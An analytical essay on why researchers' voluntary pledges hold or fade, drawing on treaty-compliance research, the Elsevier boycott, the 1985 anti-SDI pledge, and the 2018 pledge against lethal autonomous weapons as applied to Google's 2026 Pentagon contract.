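# What makes voluntary commitments by researchers bind or fade over time

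## Voluntary commitments by researchers and the ones AI researchers have signed

A voluntary commitment by researchers is a public promise, not required by law, to do a certain kind of work only in a certain way or not to do it at all. Scientists have made such promises about weapons, genetic engineering and, since 2018, artificial intelligence (AI). Courts cannot enforce these promises, so anyone who organises or relies on one has a practical reason to ask what makes signatories keep it years after the publicity has passed.

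### The parts of a pledge

A pledge is a public promise that a person or organisation (the signatory) makes about its own conduct. No court enforces it. To understand a pledge, a reader needs to know who is promising what, to whom, and for how long.

When a company and its leader both sign a pledge, they make separate promises, and the leader may later change jobs. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, announced a pledge to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons, which pick out and kill a person without a human making the final decision. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, lists both Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis, its chief executive at the time, among the early signatories. Hassabis has since left that job and become chief scientist of Google's parent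 company, Alphabet, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. His promise is still his in the new job, and DeepMind is still a signatory without him. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), which sets out promises by protein designers, is more careful about who is promising. It has one list of signatories, who take on the commitments, and a separate list of supporters, who only back them.

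A voluntary commitment can be a promise to do something or a promise not to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. A company can fulfill the audit part of its promise by hiring an auditor, at least for the year. A promise not to do something, such as build a weapon, has to be kept every working day, including ten years later when an interesting project comes up and nobody else remembers the signature.

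How long a promise lasts matters most for promises to refuse something, and signatories often leave it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) has no end date. Companies that made voluntary AI commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023 intended them to stay in effect until regulations covered substantially the same ground, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*.

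A pledge, with or without an end date, can stop governing what people do in several ways. In a breach, a signatory does what the pledge rules out while it still stands. In a withdrawal, a signatory says openly that the promise no longer holds. In a lapse, the pledge ends through neglect, without an announcement. In a reinterpretation, a signatory keeps the wording but narrows what it forbids. Outsiders will usually notice a withdrawal but may well miss the other three.

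When someone promises a friend to return a book, the friend can complain if it doesn't come back, or can release them from the promise. Nobody has that role when the promise is made to the public. No one can release the 2018 signatories, and no one in particular is responsible for complaining about them. Companies have more often made promises to governments, which can at least ask questions, but governments change. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records promises that companies made to Britain and South Korea in May of that year. The accompanying British press release now carries a notice that it dates from the Sunak government of 2022 to 2024. The Biden administration, which also obtained promises from companies, has left office too. Neither change of government cancelled the companies' promises, but the officials who had obtained them were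 no longer there to check on them.

A petition asks someone else to act. Its signatories promise nothing about their own conduct, so they have nothing to breach.

### What "voluntary" and "binding" mean

A commitment is voluntary if no law required the signatory to make it, but the signatory may still have been under pressure. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting of 29 September 2026 and did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so a company could evidently decline. But the companies attending were dealing with a government that had been restricting their products. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how export controls had put two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks that summer. Companies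 that signed under those conditions may have acted from conviction, prudence, or both.

"Binding" is the harder word, because people use it for three different kinds of force.

The accord has no legal force, meaning that no court can order anyone to perform or pay under it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Promises can acquire legal force later if a legislature writes them into a statute or an employer writes them into a contract, and the accord's text allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

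The moral force of a commitment is the obligation people have to keep it because they gave their word. President Trump presumably meant this when he called the accord "morally binding", although he also likened it to a constitution, which is an odd comparison because no court will apply the accord. Moral force can work without anyone else knowing, as when a researcher turns down a project because of a commitment signed years ago and tells no one. But signatories decide for themselves whether a commitment applies, and those with a stake in the answer can usually find a reason why this project is different. Companies raise a further difficulty, since philosophers dispute whether an organisation can have moral obligations beyond those of the people running it.

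Social force comes from colleagues who disapprove, journalists who report the breach, and customers or funders who go elsewhere. It works only when those people know what the signatory promised, can see what the signatory did, and care about the difference. It also depends on how seriously they took the promise when it was made. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the same accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. A company that drops its auditor two years from now will face milder criticism if people have accepted Johnson's description rather than Trump's.

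A pledge by definition has no legal force, so it can bind its signatories only morally or socially. It loses its moral force when signatories change their minds and its social force when other people stop paying attention.

### Five things that might make the difference

Precision might matter because loose wording makes it easier for a signatory to do something close to the forbidden act and call it allowed. Checking might matter because an undiscovered breach doesn't harm the signatory's reputation. The consequences of a breach might matter because someone who stands to lose a job, money or the respect of colleagues has a reason to keep the promise even after ceasing to believe in it. Dependence on others might matter because a signatory who holds back alone may only hand the work to a rival, a predicament named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for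 safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Institutional backing, meaning support from a body with money, rules or powers that outlast the signatories' enthusiasm, might matter because such a body can keep reminding people of the commitment and recruiting new ones after the founders have moved on.

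All five expectations are plausible, but each has a weakness. A precise text goes out of date as the technology changes. Strict checking and heavy burdens discourage people from signing. A pledge that takes effect only once others join may never take effect. An institution can also lose interest or start to pursue its own goals.

### AI commitments since 2018

- July 2018: signatories of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised to take no part in such weapons and called on governments to make laws against them. Conn counted 2,400 individuals and over 160 companies and organisations at the launch, and the total later reached 5,218.
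- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the Biden administration. They included security testing before release and sharing information about risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).
- March 2024: scientists who use AI to design proteins agreed to ten commitments on research, safety evaluation and the purchase of synthetic DNA. The text grew out of a summit in October 2023 at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, as UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* recounts, and had 186 signatories by April 2025.
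- May 2024: sixteen companies promised, around the AI summit in Seoul, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, in the UK government's summary. Eight of them had already agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to "deepen" access to their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.
- July 2026: employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,324 by the start of August.
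- September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They agreed to internal controls, a team to test those controls, an external auditor and a supervising committee of the board.

Five of the six contain a promise. The other, *Pacing the Frontier*, contains only a request, and Anthropic called it a "petition" when endorsing it, as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan notes that it does not ask any company to slow down at the moment. A signatory could spend the following year speeding up automated AI research as fast as possible without breaking any promise. Petitions and pledges are easy to confuse because both are a short text above a long list of names, and some of the names recur. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google, signed both the 2018 pledge, which limits what she may work on, and the 2026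 statement, which does not.

The 2018 pledge comban individual promise with an appeal to governments. The promise was new. Some of the same people had earlier signed letters asking the United Nations to consider rules on autonomous weapons, but DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) describes the pledge as the first time they had individually undertaken not to develop the technology. Requests for others to act have remained common since. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes it as urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The letter was a request to their employers rather than a personal commitment.

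A request can still create some expectation about how the people who make it will behave. Someone who has publicly asked for the means to slow AI down will look foolish if they lobby against those means a year later. But critics could accuse them only of inconsistency, which is a weaker charge than breaking a promise.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, has since tried to move from the request towards a promise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on 22 November 2026 he proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal covers who would make the promise and roughly when it would end, but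 it has no figure for the limit and no starting date, so developers do not yet have a definite act to promise.

Individual researchers promise something about their own work in only two of the documents, the 2018 pledge and the protein designers' commitments. In the other three documents that promise an act, the promise comes from companies.

### Why individuals are a different kind of promiser

Researchers change jobs. Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon had worked at both before he resigned in 2026 with a warning about where the two companies were heading. A personal pledge stays with the person who made it, which is a strength because no board can vote to drop it. But a promise not to "support" some technology may mean one thing in a university laboratory and another in a company with hundreds of products, so the signatory has to work out again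 what it forbids after every move. Companies and states also change leaders, but the new leaders inherit a record of earlier commitments.

Researchers also don't control what their employers do. An employee can decline a task, but the employer still chooses the customers, and someone writing general-purpose software may not learn which customers use it or for what. In October 2026 two researchers who had left Google DeepMind over Google's military work, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, drew attention to a clause in British staff contracts that barred staff from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google then told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and dropped the post-employment ban for new hires, but left existing contracts unchanged. British law voids such terms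 where they would prevent a protected disclosure, which is roughly a public-interest report of a crime, a breach of law or a danger to health and safety. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but feared it would silence colleagues anyway.

In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A researcher's employment contract has legal force, or seems to, while a voluntary pledge binds only in non-legal ways. If a researcher resigns to avoid breaking a pledge but feels unable to say why, colleagues who signed it never learn that someone gave up a job to keep it.

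Individuals also leave few public records. Governments, reporters and competitors watch what a large company releases, and rival states spend heavily on watching one another, but hardly anyone could say what one engineer among several thousand signatories worked on last spring. Some signatories don't even give their names. In a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July 2026, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymity does little harm to a petition, whose message lies mostly in how many people sign. An anonymous pledge would be close to worthless as a public promise, because outsiders could never connect the signature with what the person did afterwards.

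## The difference between a pledge that is kept and one that changes conduct

A long record of kept pledges would not show whether the pledges had changed anyone's conduct, even if every signatory gave a name and outsiders could follow all of them for years. A vegetarian can pledge never to eat beef and keep the pledge for life without changing a single meal. Pledges not to do a certain kind of work have the same problem, because the people who sign them tend to dislike the work already.

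### Keeping rate, effect and screening

A pledge's keeping rate is the share of signatories who have not breached it by a given date, which anyone with good records can calculate. Screening occurs when a pledge tends to attract people who would have acted as it requires even without signing. The pledge's effect is the difference between what signatories did and what they would have done had they not signed. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because the same person can't both sign and not sign, so estimating it requires comparing signatories with other people.

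Suppose 1,000 researchers pledge to refuse military funding. Over the next ten years, 700 of them never see an offer that tempts them. Of the other 300, 120 give in, so 88% of the signatories keep the pledge. Suppose also that half of the non-signatories who face the same temptation take the money. Without the pledge, 150 of the 300 would have given in, so the pledge changes the conduct of 30 people, which is 3% of the signatories and 10% of those who were tempted. The organisers could truthfully report that 88% kept the pledge, but 85% would have avoided military funding without it.

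Screening affects comparisons between the signatories and the profession at large. Suppose 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen non-signatories feel tempted, because fewer of them object to the work, and half of those 600 give in.

| Group of 1,000 | Tempted | Gave in | Share who refrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 300 | 120 | 88% |
| The same people, had they not signed | 300 | 150 | 85% |
| Non-signatories chosen at random | 600 | 300 | 70% |

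Screening accounts for 15 of the 18 percentage points separating signatories from the profession, and the pledge's effect on conduct accounts for the other 3.

The figure of 30 people depends heavily on the guess that equally tempted non-signatories refrain half the time. If they refrain 60% of the time, 120 signatories would have given in without the pledge, the same number as did with it, so the pledge had no effect. If they refrain 40% of the time, the pledge changed the conduct of 60 people. The keeping rate is 88% in every case. The comparison with non-signatories may also overstate the pledge's effect, because two people can want the same grant equally badly while only one has scruples about it, and that person is more likely to have signed.

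A pledge that is often broken can also do more good than one that is usually kept. If all 1,000 signatories were tempted and 500 gave in, only 50% would have kept the pledge. But if 900 would have given in without it, the pledge changed the conduct of 400 people.

Of the four ways a pledge can stop governing conduct, only breach lowers the keeping rate. A researcher who withdraws from a pledge to refuse military funding and then accepts the money has not broken the pledge, because it no longer stood. A researcher who decides that "military funding" never meant a grant for pure mathematics has reinterpreted the pledge and kept it on that reading, though an outsider who reads it differently will count a breach. A pledge can also lapse. If no one has mentioned it for fifteen years, a signatory who takes the money may have forgotten signing, and it is unclear whether there was still a promise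 to break. The keeping rate can therefore be 100% while half the signatories are doing work they pledged not to do. A fair count would list withdrawals beside breaches and state whose reading of the text it used.

### Do promises constrain people or only screen them?

Political scientists have argued about this difference in treaties for thirty years. In the early 1990s a group of scholars found that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, although hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but disputed the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district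 that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to violate. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed judging a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if cheating brings two periods of punishment. The deepest sustainable cut is about 37%, and it requires the threat of endless punishment. The exact figures depend on the model's invented settings, but the reasoning applies widely. A good record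 of keeping easy promises is weak evidence of how people will treat hard ones.

Those who draft researchers' pledges also choose how much to ask of signatories. A signatory of the 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons who works on medical imaging may never be offered work that the pledge rules out. An engineer who builds guidance systems for drones might have to leave a job to keep the same pledge. If nearly all the signatories are like the medical imaging researcher, the pledge can be kept very widely and still have hardly any effect on what they do.

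von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to separate the two statistically. Her case was Article VIII of the treaty behind the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. She had yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%, which looks like a triumph for the treaty. But she compared such figures to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Any difference between the groups at the end might come from the treatment or from whatever made people choose it.

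The timing supported her suspicion. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The IMF's practice helps to explain this, since its staff usually pressed governments to remove their restrictions first and then sign. Countries that eventually signed had also restricted payments less than the others long before that.

To estimate the effect of signing itself, von Stein modelled a government's decision to sign together with its later decision to restrict payments, and accounted for unmeasured causes of both, such as a sincere belief in open markets. She found that the unmeasured factors that led governments to sign also made them much less likely to restrict payments. After accounting for these factors, she found that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after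 it had lifted its restrictions. The difference virtually disappeared from the second year. An earlier study of the same data by Beth Simmons, which controlled only for measured causes, had found a difference of up to 27 points.

Replying in the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agreed in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that treaties screen governments, but argued that treaties can also constrain them. In their account, only a government that means to comply will go to the trouble of ratifying. If it later meets a crisis it didn't foresee, it will try harder to keep complying than a government that never signed, because it has staked its reputation. They added that a country may improve its conduct before signing because it plans to sign, in which case some of that earlier improvement is also due to the treaty.

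They also criticized the statistics, and this objection seems serious. One variable in von Stein's model predicted signature perfectly, which means the estimates do not converge on the right answer however much data is added. When they removed her correction for screening and kept the rest of her model, the estimate for the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between her result and the earlier one therefore came from other choices, chiefly how she handled time. For their own estimate, they matched countries that signed with countries that did not, choosing pairs with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar signs of political will, such as membership of the world trade agreement. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

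That interval runs from a slight effect to an enormous one. Simmons and Hopkins concede that pairing countries on factors researchers can measure doesn't remove the influence of factors they can't. The exchange doesn't settle the size of the effect, but all three authors found some effect soon after the commitment, and none of them would infer it from the compliance figures alone. There is little evidence of a longer-lasting effect. The paired comparison stops one year after signature, and the effect von Stein estimates has faded by then or soon after.

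Researchers' pledges differ from Article VIII in ways that probably weaken both mechanisms. Von Stein argues that the treaty screens well because joining is difficult, since a government has to give up its restrictions and win a political argument at home before it signs. Adding a name to a web page takes a minute, so a pledge will also attract people who were moved by a news story or didn't want to be the only one in their department to refuse. A scientist who breaks a pledge also has less to fear than a finance ministry whose creditors are watching.

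Screening is still useful. A government or an employer can use a list of 5,000 people who dislike a kind of work to learn who will be hard to recruit, even if the list changes nobody. But screening can't hold people whose views or circumstances change. Von Stein drew that conclusion about Article VIII, where the commitment appeared to have little power once the conditions behind the signature had gone. A researcher's pledge that only screens will last as long as its signers' opinions, and it is tested when a signer has a new employer or a grant application due and no longer feels so strongly.

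### The boycott of Elsevier

The best-measured pledge by researchers is the Cost of Knowledge, a boycott of the publisher Elsevier. Academics who objected to Elsevier's prices and lobbying began signing it in early 2012, after a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. They could promise not to publish in its journals, not to referee for them, and not to edit them. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) examined how many had kept the promise not to publish, which over 80% of the nearly 16,000 signatories had made.

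The three psychologists studied about 500 signatories each in chemistry and psychology, compiling each person's publications from sources such as Google Scholar, ResearchGate and personal websites. Most Elsevier articles print the date the journal received the manuscript. By comparing that date with the date of the signature, the psychologists could tell whether someone had submitted a paper after promising not to. When the dates were missing, they gave the signatory the benefit of the doubt, even if a breach looked fairly obvious.

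Of the signatories sampled, 21% could not be identified, 19% had apparently published nothing since signing, 23% had published with Elsevier, and 37% had published only elsewhere. The reported breach rate of 38% is based only on those who kept publishing (23 / (23 + 37)). That is sensible, because someone who writes no papers cannot break a promise about where to send them. Including those who published nothing would lower the rate to 29%, with no change in anyone's behaviour.

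Some of the 38% may not deserve blame. Papers have several authors, and the first or last author usually picks the journal. Signatories were neither first nor last author in 65% of cases in chemistry and 46% in psychology, which may partly explain why more chemists (29% of the sample) than psychologists (17%) published in Elsevier journals. A few had said when signing that they might not always have a choice. Others may not have known that Elsevier owned the journal, since it had acquired titles such as *Cell* and *Neuron* by buying their publisher. Some of the articles also appeared in open-access journals, where the complaint about restricted access hardly applies.

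Other limits of the study made its figure too low by leaving breaches uncounted. It missed papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected or were still considering, and it didn't cover refereeing or editing. Tal Yarkoni, who signed in 2012, said four years later that he had sent Elsevier no papers and had turned down its requests for reviews, except twice, when a manuscript built so heavily on his own work that he thought nobody else could judge it properly. He said he would make these exceptions again. A strict reader would count them as breaches, but the study could not have detected them.

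If the same share of those still keeping the pledge broke it each year, a loss of 38% over four years would mean about 11% a year, since the fourth root of 0.62 is about 0.89. Of 100 publishing signatories, 89 would still be keeping the pledge after one year, 79 after two, 70 after three, 62 after four and about 30 after ten. The true yearly loss may be slightly higher, because four years was the longest that anyone in the sample could have been bound.

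The data don't show that signatories broke the pledge at a constant rate. The less committed may have broken it early, leaving a determined core. If 30% broke it in the first year and 4% of the remainder in each later year, the total after four years would again be 38%, but about 48 of the 100 would still be keeping it after ten. Breaches could also cluster in later years, as the cause drops out of the news or as junior scientists come up for permanent jobs. *Have scientists lost interest again?* (Shieber, 2012) tracked the daily count of new signatures, which fell from several hundred at first to about a hundred, dropped further after Elsevier stopped backing a bill against open access, and jumped after press coverage in March and April. Attention clearly affected who signed. Finding out whether it also affected who kept their word would require a study that recorded the year of each signatory's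 first breach, because a single total taken after four years can't show this.

The larger gap is that Heyman and colleagues had no comparison group, so they measured whether signatories kept the pledge, not whether it changed their conduct. To estimate its effect, they would have needed to know what share of chemists and psychologists of similar age, standing and opinions who hadn't signed published with Elsevier over the same years. If that share was 38%, the same as among signatories, the pledge had no effect on how many signatories published there, but if it was 70%, the pledge nearly halved the number who did. Counting papers as well as people would also help, because the study counts a chemist who went from ten Elsevier papers to one as having broken the pledge, although it may have changed nine decisions.

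It is hard to tell whether a pledge changed even one person's conduct. Yarkoni avoided Elsevier for four years, which by his own account required a little extra thought, on two or three occasions, about where to send a manuscript. He had known about many of the company's practices before he signed, and he still objected to them in 2016, so he might have behaved the same way without the pledge.

### The pledge against "Star Wars" money

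In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". Signatories called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS). By 13 May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Illinois physicist John Kogut, one of the organisers, later gave a total of nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, including almost 60% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

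Physicists signed the petition most readily. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty members had signed by the end of September 1985, the American Institute of Physics reported in its magazine that November, but the petition had made less headway among the university's engineers. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, especially those who worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. In the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, James Ionson, chief scientist of the SDI office, said that the "vast majority" of signatories worked in fields "not germane" to the programme.

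Ionson had an obvious interest in playing down the pledge, and his claim was too sweeping. A missile shield needs a lot of software, and *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985) is a similar refusal signed by eight computer scientists. Still, the general pattern fits screening, since support was strong among people SDI could often do without and weaker where the contracts were more likely to go.

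Scientists at industrial and government laboratories circulated a letter to Congress against the programme, with several eminent sponsors, but it included no promise to refuse funds. Physics Today explained that laboratory staff have little control over where their money comes from, so for some of them a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign. Refusing funds would have been hardest for these scientists, so a pledge could have changed their conduct the most, but they had none to sign.

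The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed space weapons, paid for a survey that same spring of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They thought SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, so the organisers were recruiting in a profession that already leaned their way. But they also favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%. Evidently many opposed the shield but saw nothing wrong with studying it. A physicist with those views might well have accepted a research grant, and if the pledge persuaded such people to refuse, it had an effect that counting opponents would not reveal.

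The signatories' conduct may not have mattered much to the programme itself. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that SDI's office for university research received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and had money for about a tenth of them. If a physicist stayed away, another applicant would take the grant. Lisbeth Gronlund, who helped write the Cornell petition, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. The organisers also wanted to persuade Congress and the public, and a long list of distinguished names could help with that whatever the signatories did later.

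Nobody seems to have published a count of how many signatories later applied for or accepted SDI money, so the share who kept the pledge is unknown, and so is its effect on their conduct. The graduate students, who made up more than two-fifths of the names in May 1986, would be the most interesting group to follow, because most of them had not yet reached the stage of their careers when scientists seek grants.

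Even a complete list of grants might not show whether a signatory who never took SDI funds had turned them down or never had the chance to take them. At a Senate hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, said he had little interest in giving the department's money to people who were outspoken against its aims.

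## How precisely the promised act is described

The physicists who pledged to refuse "Star Wars" money made a promise that was fairly easy to check, since a scientist either took funds from that one programme or did not. The 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons is much harder to apply. Google signed a contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, and it is still unclear whether some of the pledge's best-known signatories broke their promise by staying at the company.

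A pledge is precise to the extent that an outsider who knew all the facts could decide whether a signatory had broken it. Clearer wording wouldn't help outsiders discover a grant that a physicist had hidden. But the wording is imprecise if everyone knows about the grant and people still disagree about whether it counts as Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) money. Organisers could measure precision before they launch a pledge by asking ten people to judge the same twenty invented cases and counting those on which all ten agree.

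Whether a promise holds depends partly on five parts of its wording: the actor (who makes the promise), the verb (what they will or won't do), the object (what they will or won't do it to), the threshold (how much of the act counts) and the duration (how long the promise lasts). If even one part is unclear, it can be hard to tell whether someone has kept the promise. The boycott of Elsevier had a clear object, the company's journals, but Heyman and colleagues still had to decide whether a chemist in the middle of a list of authors had "published" in a journal that somebody else chose.

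*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) treats precision as one of three ways rules between states can be more or less like law. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. The other two are obligation, which is how strongly the rule binds the parties, and delegation, which is how much authority the parties have given to someone else, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. The three can vary separately, so a rule can be legally binding but very vague.

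Delegating interpretation to a third party, such as a court, can make up for a lack of precision. A driver required to take "reasonable care" can't tell from that phrase how fast to go in fog, but judges have decided thousands of such cases and will decide new ones. Usually only the signatories of a pledge interpret it, so vague wording does more damage in a pledge than in a statute.

### The 2018 pledge, part by part

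Signatories of the pledge on the Future of Life Institute's website promise to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons at any stage, from developing and making them to trading and using them.

The pledge is clearest about the weapons themselves. Conn's *About the LAWS Pledge* (2018) defines them as weapons that kill without a final human decision. It excludes the human-controlled drones of the time and systems that only defend against other weapons. The definition clearly covers a drone that picks its own victims. A swarm is harder to classify if its operator approves an area and a time window but not each killing.

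An organisation can change after it signs. DeepMind signed as a research laboratory owned by Google. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and the combined unit now builds Gemini, the family of models that Google sells. The signature might cover everything the combined unit does or only the work of the original laboratory.

The verbs cause most of the difficulty. "Participate in" suggests direct work on a weapon. The drafters must have meant "support" to cover something more, but they didn't explain what. People can support a weapon by supplying something its builders need, by helping soldiers use it, or by arguing in public that armies should have it. Taxpayers also support, very indirectly, every weapon their government buys, though the promise presumably wasn't meant to cover paying tax.

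The text sets no minimum level of involvement, so an hour's advice counts as much as a decade's work. It also has no end date, but the signatories introduce their promise by saying that international norms and laws against these weapons are "currently" absent, which a reader could take to mean that the promise ends once such laws exist.

### Google's contract with the Pentagon

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its AI for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement and that Google confirmed it had amended an existing contract. Outsiders rely on The Information, a technology news site, for the terms. It cited a person familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its account, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

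By that account, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

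Contracts normally state duties with "shall" or "must". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* describes "should not" as advisory and says the contract leaves "appropriate human oversight and control" undefined. Even if the clause said "shall not", it would permit weapons that the pledge rules out. An officer who watches a swarm on a screen and can call it back exercises some oversight, but no human makes the final decision about each death, so the swarm could satisfy the contract and still fit Conn's definition.

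More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to guarantee the company would not become associated with harmful uses. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google can't see what people ask its models there or what they do with the answers.

### Alex Turner's argument

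Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop the deal and left the company on 9 June 2026. He set out his reasons in an article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Part of his case concerns colleagues who had signed the 2018 pledge. He names DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two senior Google researchers, Raia Hadsell and Jay Yagnik, and Jeff Dean, who was then Google's chief scientist. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

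1. Signatories promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. The contract permits the Pentagon to use Gemini in such weapons, because that use can be lawful and the clause discouraging it isn't binding.
3. The Pentagon wants to use AI in such weapons.
4. People who stay at Google and keep building Gemini are improving a product for that customer on those terms, and this amounts to supporting the weapons.
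5. A signatory therefore has three honest options, which are to explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, to say openly that they no longer hold to it and why, or to quit.

The first premise comes directly from the text. The second relies on a contract that Google hasn't published, and a firmer clause in the full document would weaken it. As evidence for the third, Turner notes that the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons in 2026 than for the Marines. The Next Web puts the request for the department's autonomous warfare group at $54.6 billion. Autonomous warfare can include machines that scout or carry supplies, so we can't tell from these sums how much would go to weapons that kill without a human decision, but they make it hard to argue that the Pentagon has no interest in such weapons.

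The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, and its conclusion asks for less than that premise seems to justify. If staying at Google were simply support, no explanation could reconcile it with the pledge, and the first of the three options would be impossible. By offering that option, Turner allows that a signatory might have a defensible reading of the text. His complaint about silence holds even if he is wrong about "support", because people who rely on a public promise can fairly ask its makers what they think it means after an event like this one.

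Turner sometimes makes stronger claims that do need the fourth premise. He writes that Dean's pledge required him to threaten to leave if Google signed, and that the contract and Google's 2025 removal of its ban on weapons work appear to violate DeepMind's own pledge.

### Is building the model "support"?

Turner himself raises the objection that permitting something differs from supporting it, since a contract can fail to rule out autonomous weapons without helping anyone build one. He replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", because Google chose terms under which it would never learn what its customer did.

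The reply is a good answer to someone who pleads ignorance, but it is less convincing as a reading of "support", which ordinarily implies some knowledge or purpose. A hardware shop doesn't support burglary by selling crowbars, though it comes close if the customer has talked about breaking into houses. The reported duty to adjust safety filters helps Turner's case more than the blindfold does, because an engineer who loosens a filter so that a model will help select targets has done more than permit the targeting. But only some employees would do that work, and Turner's argument covers everyone who signed the pledge and still builds Gemini.

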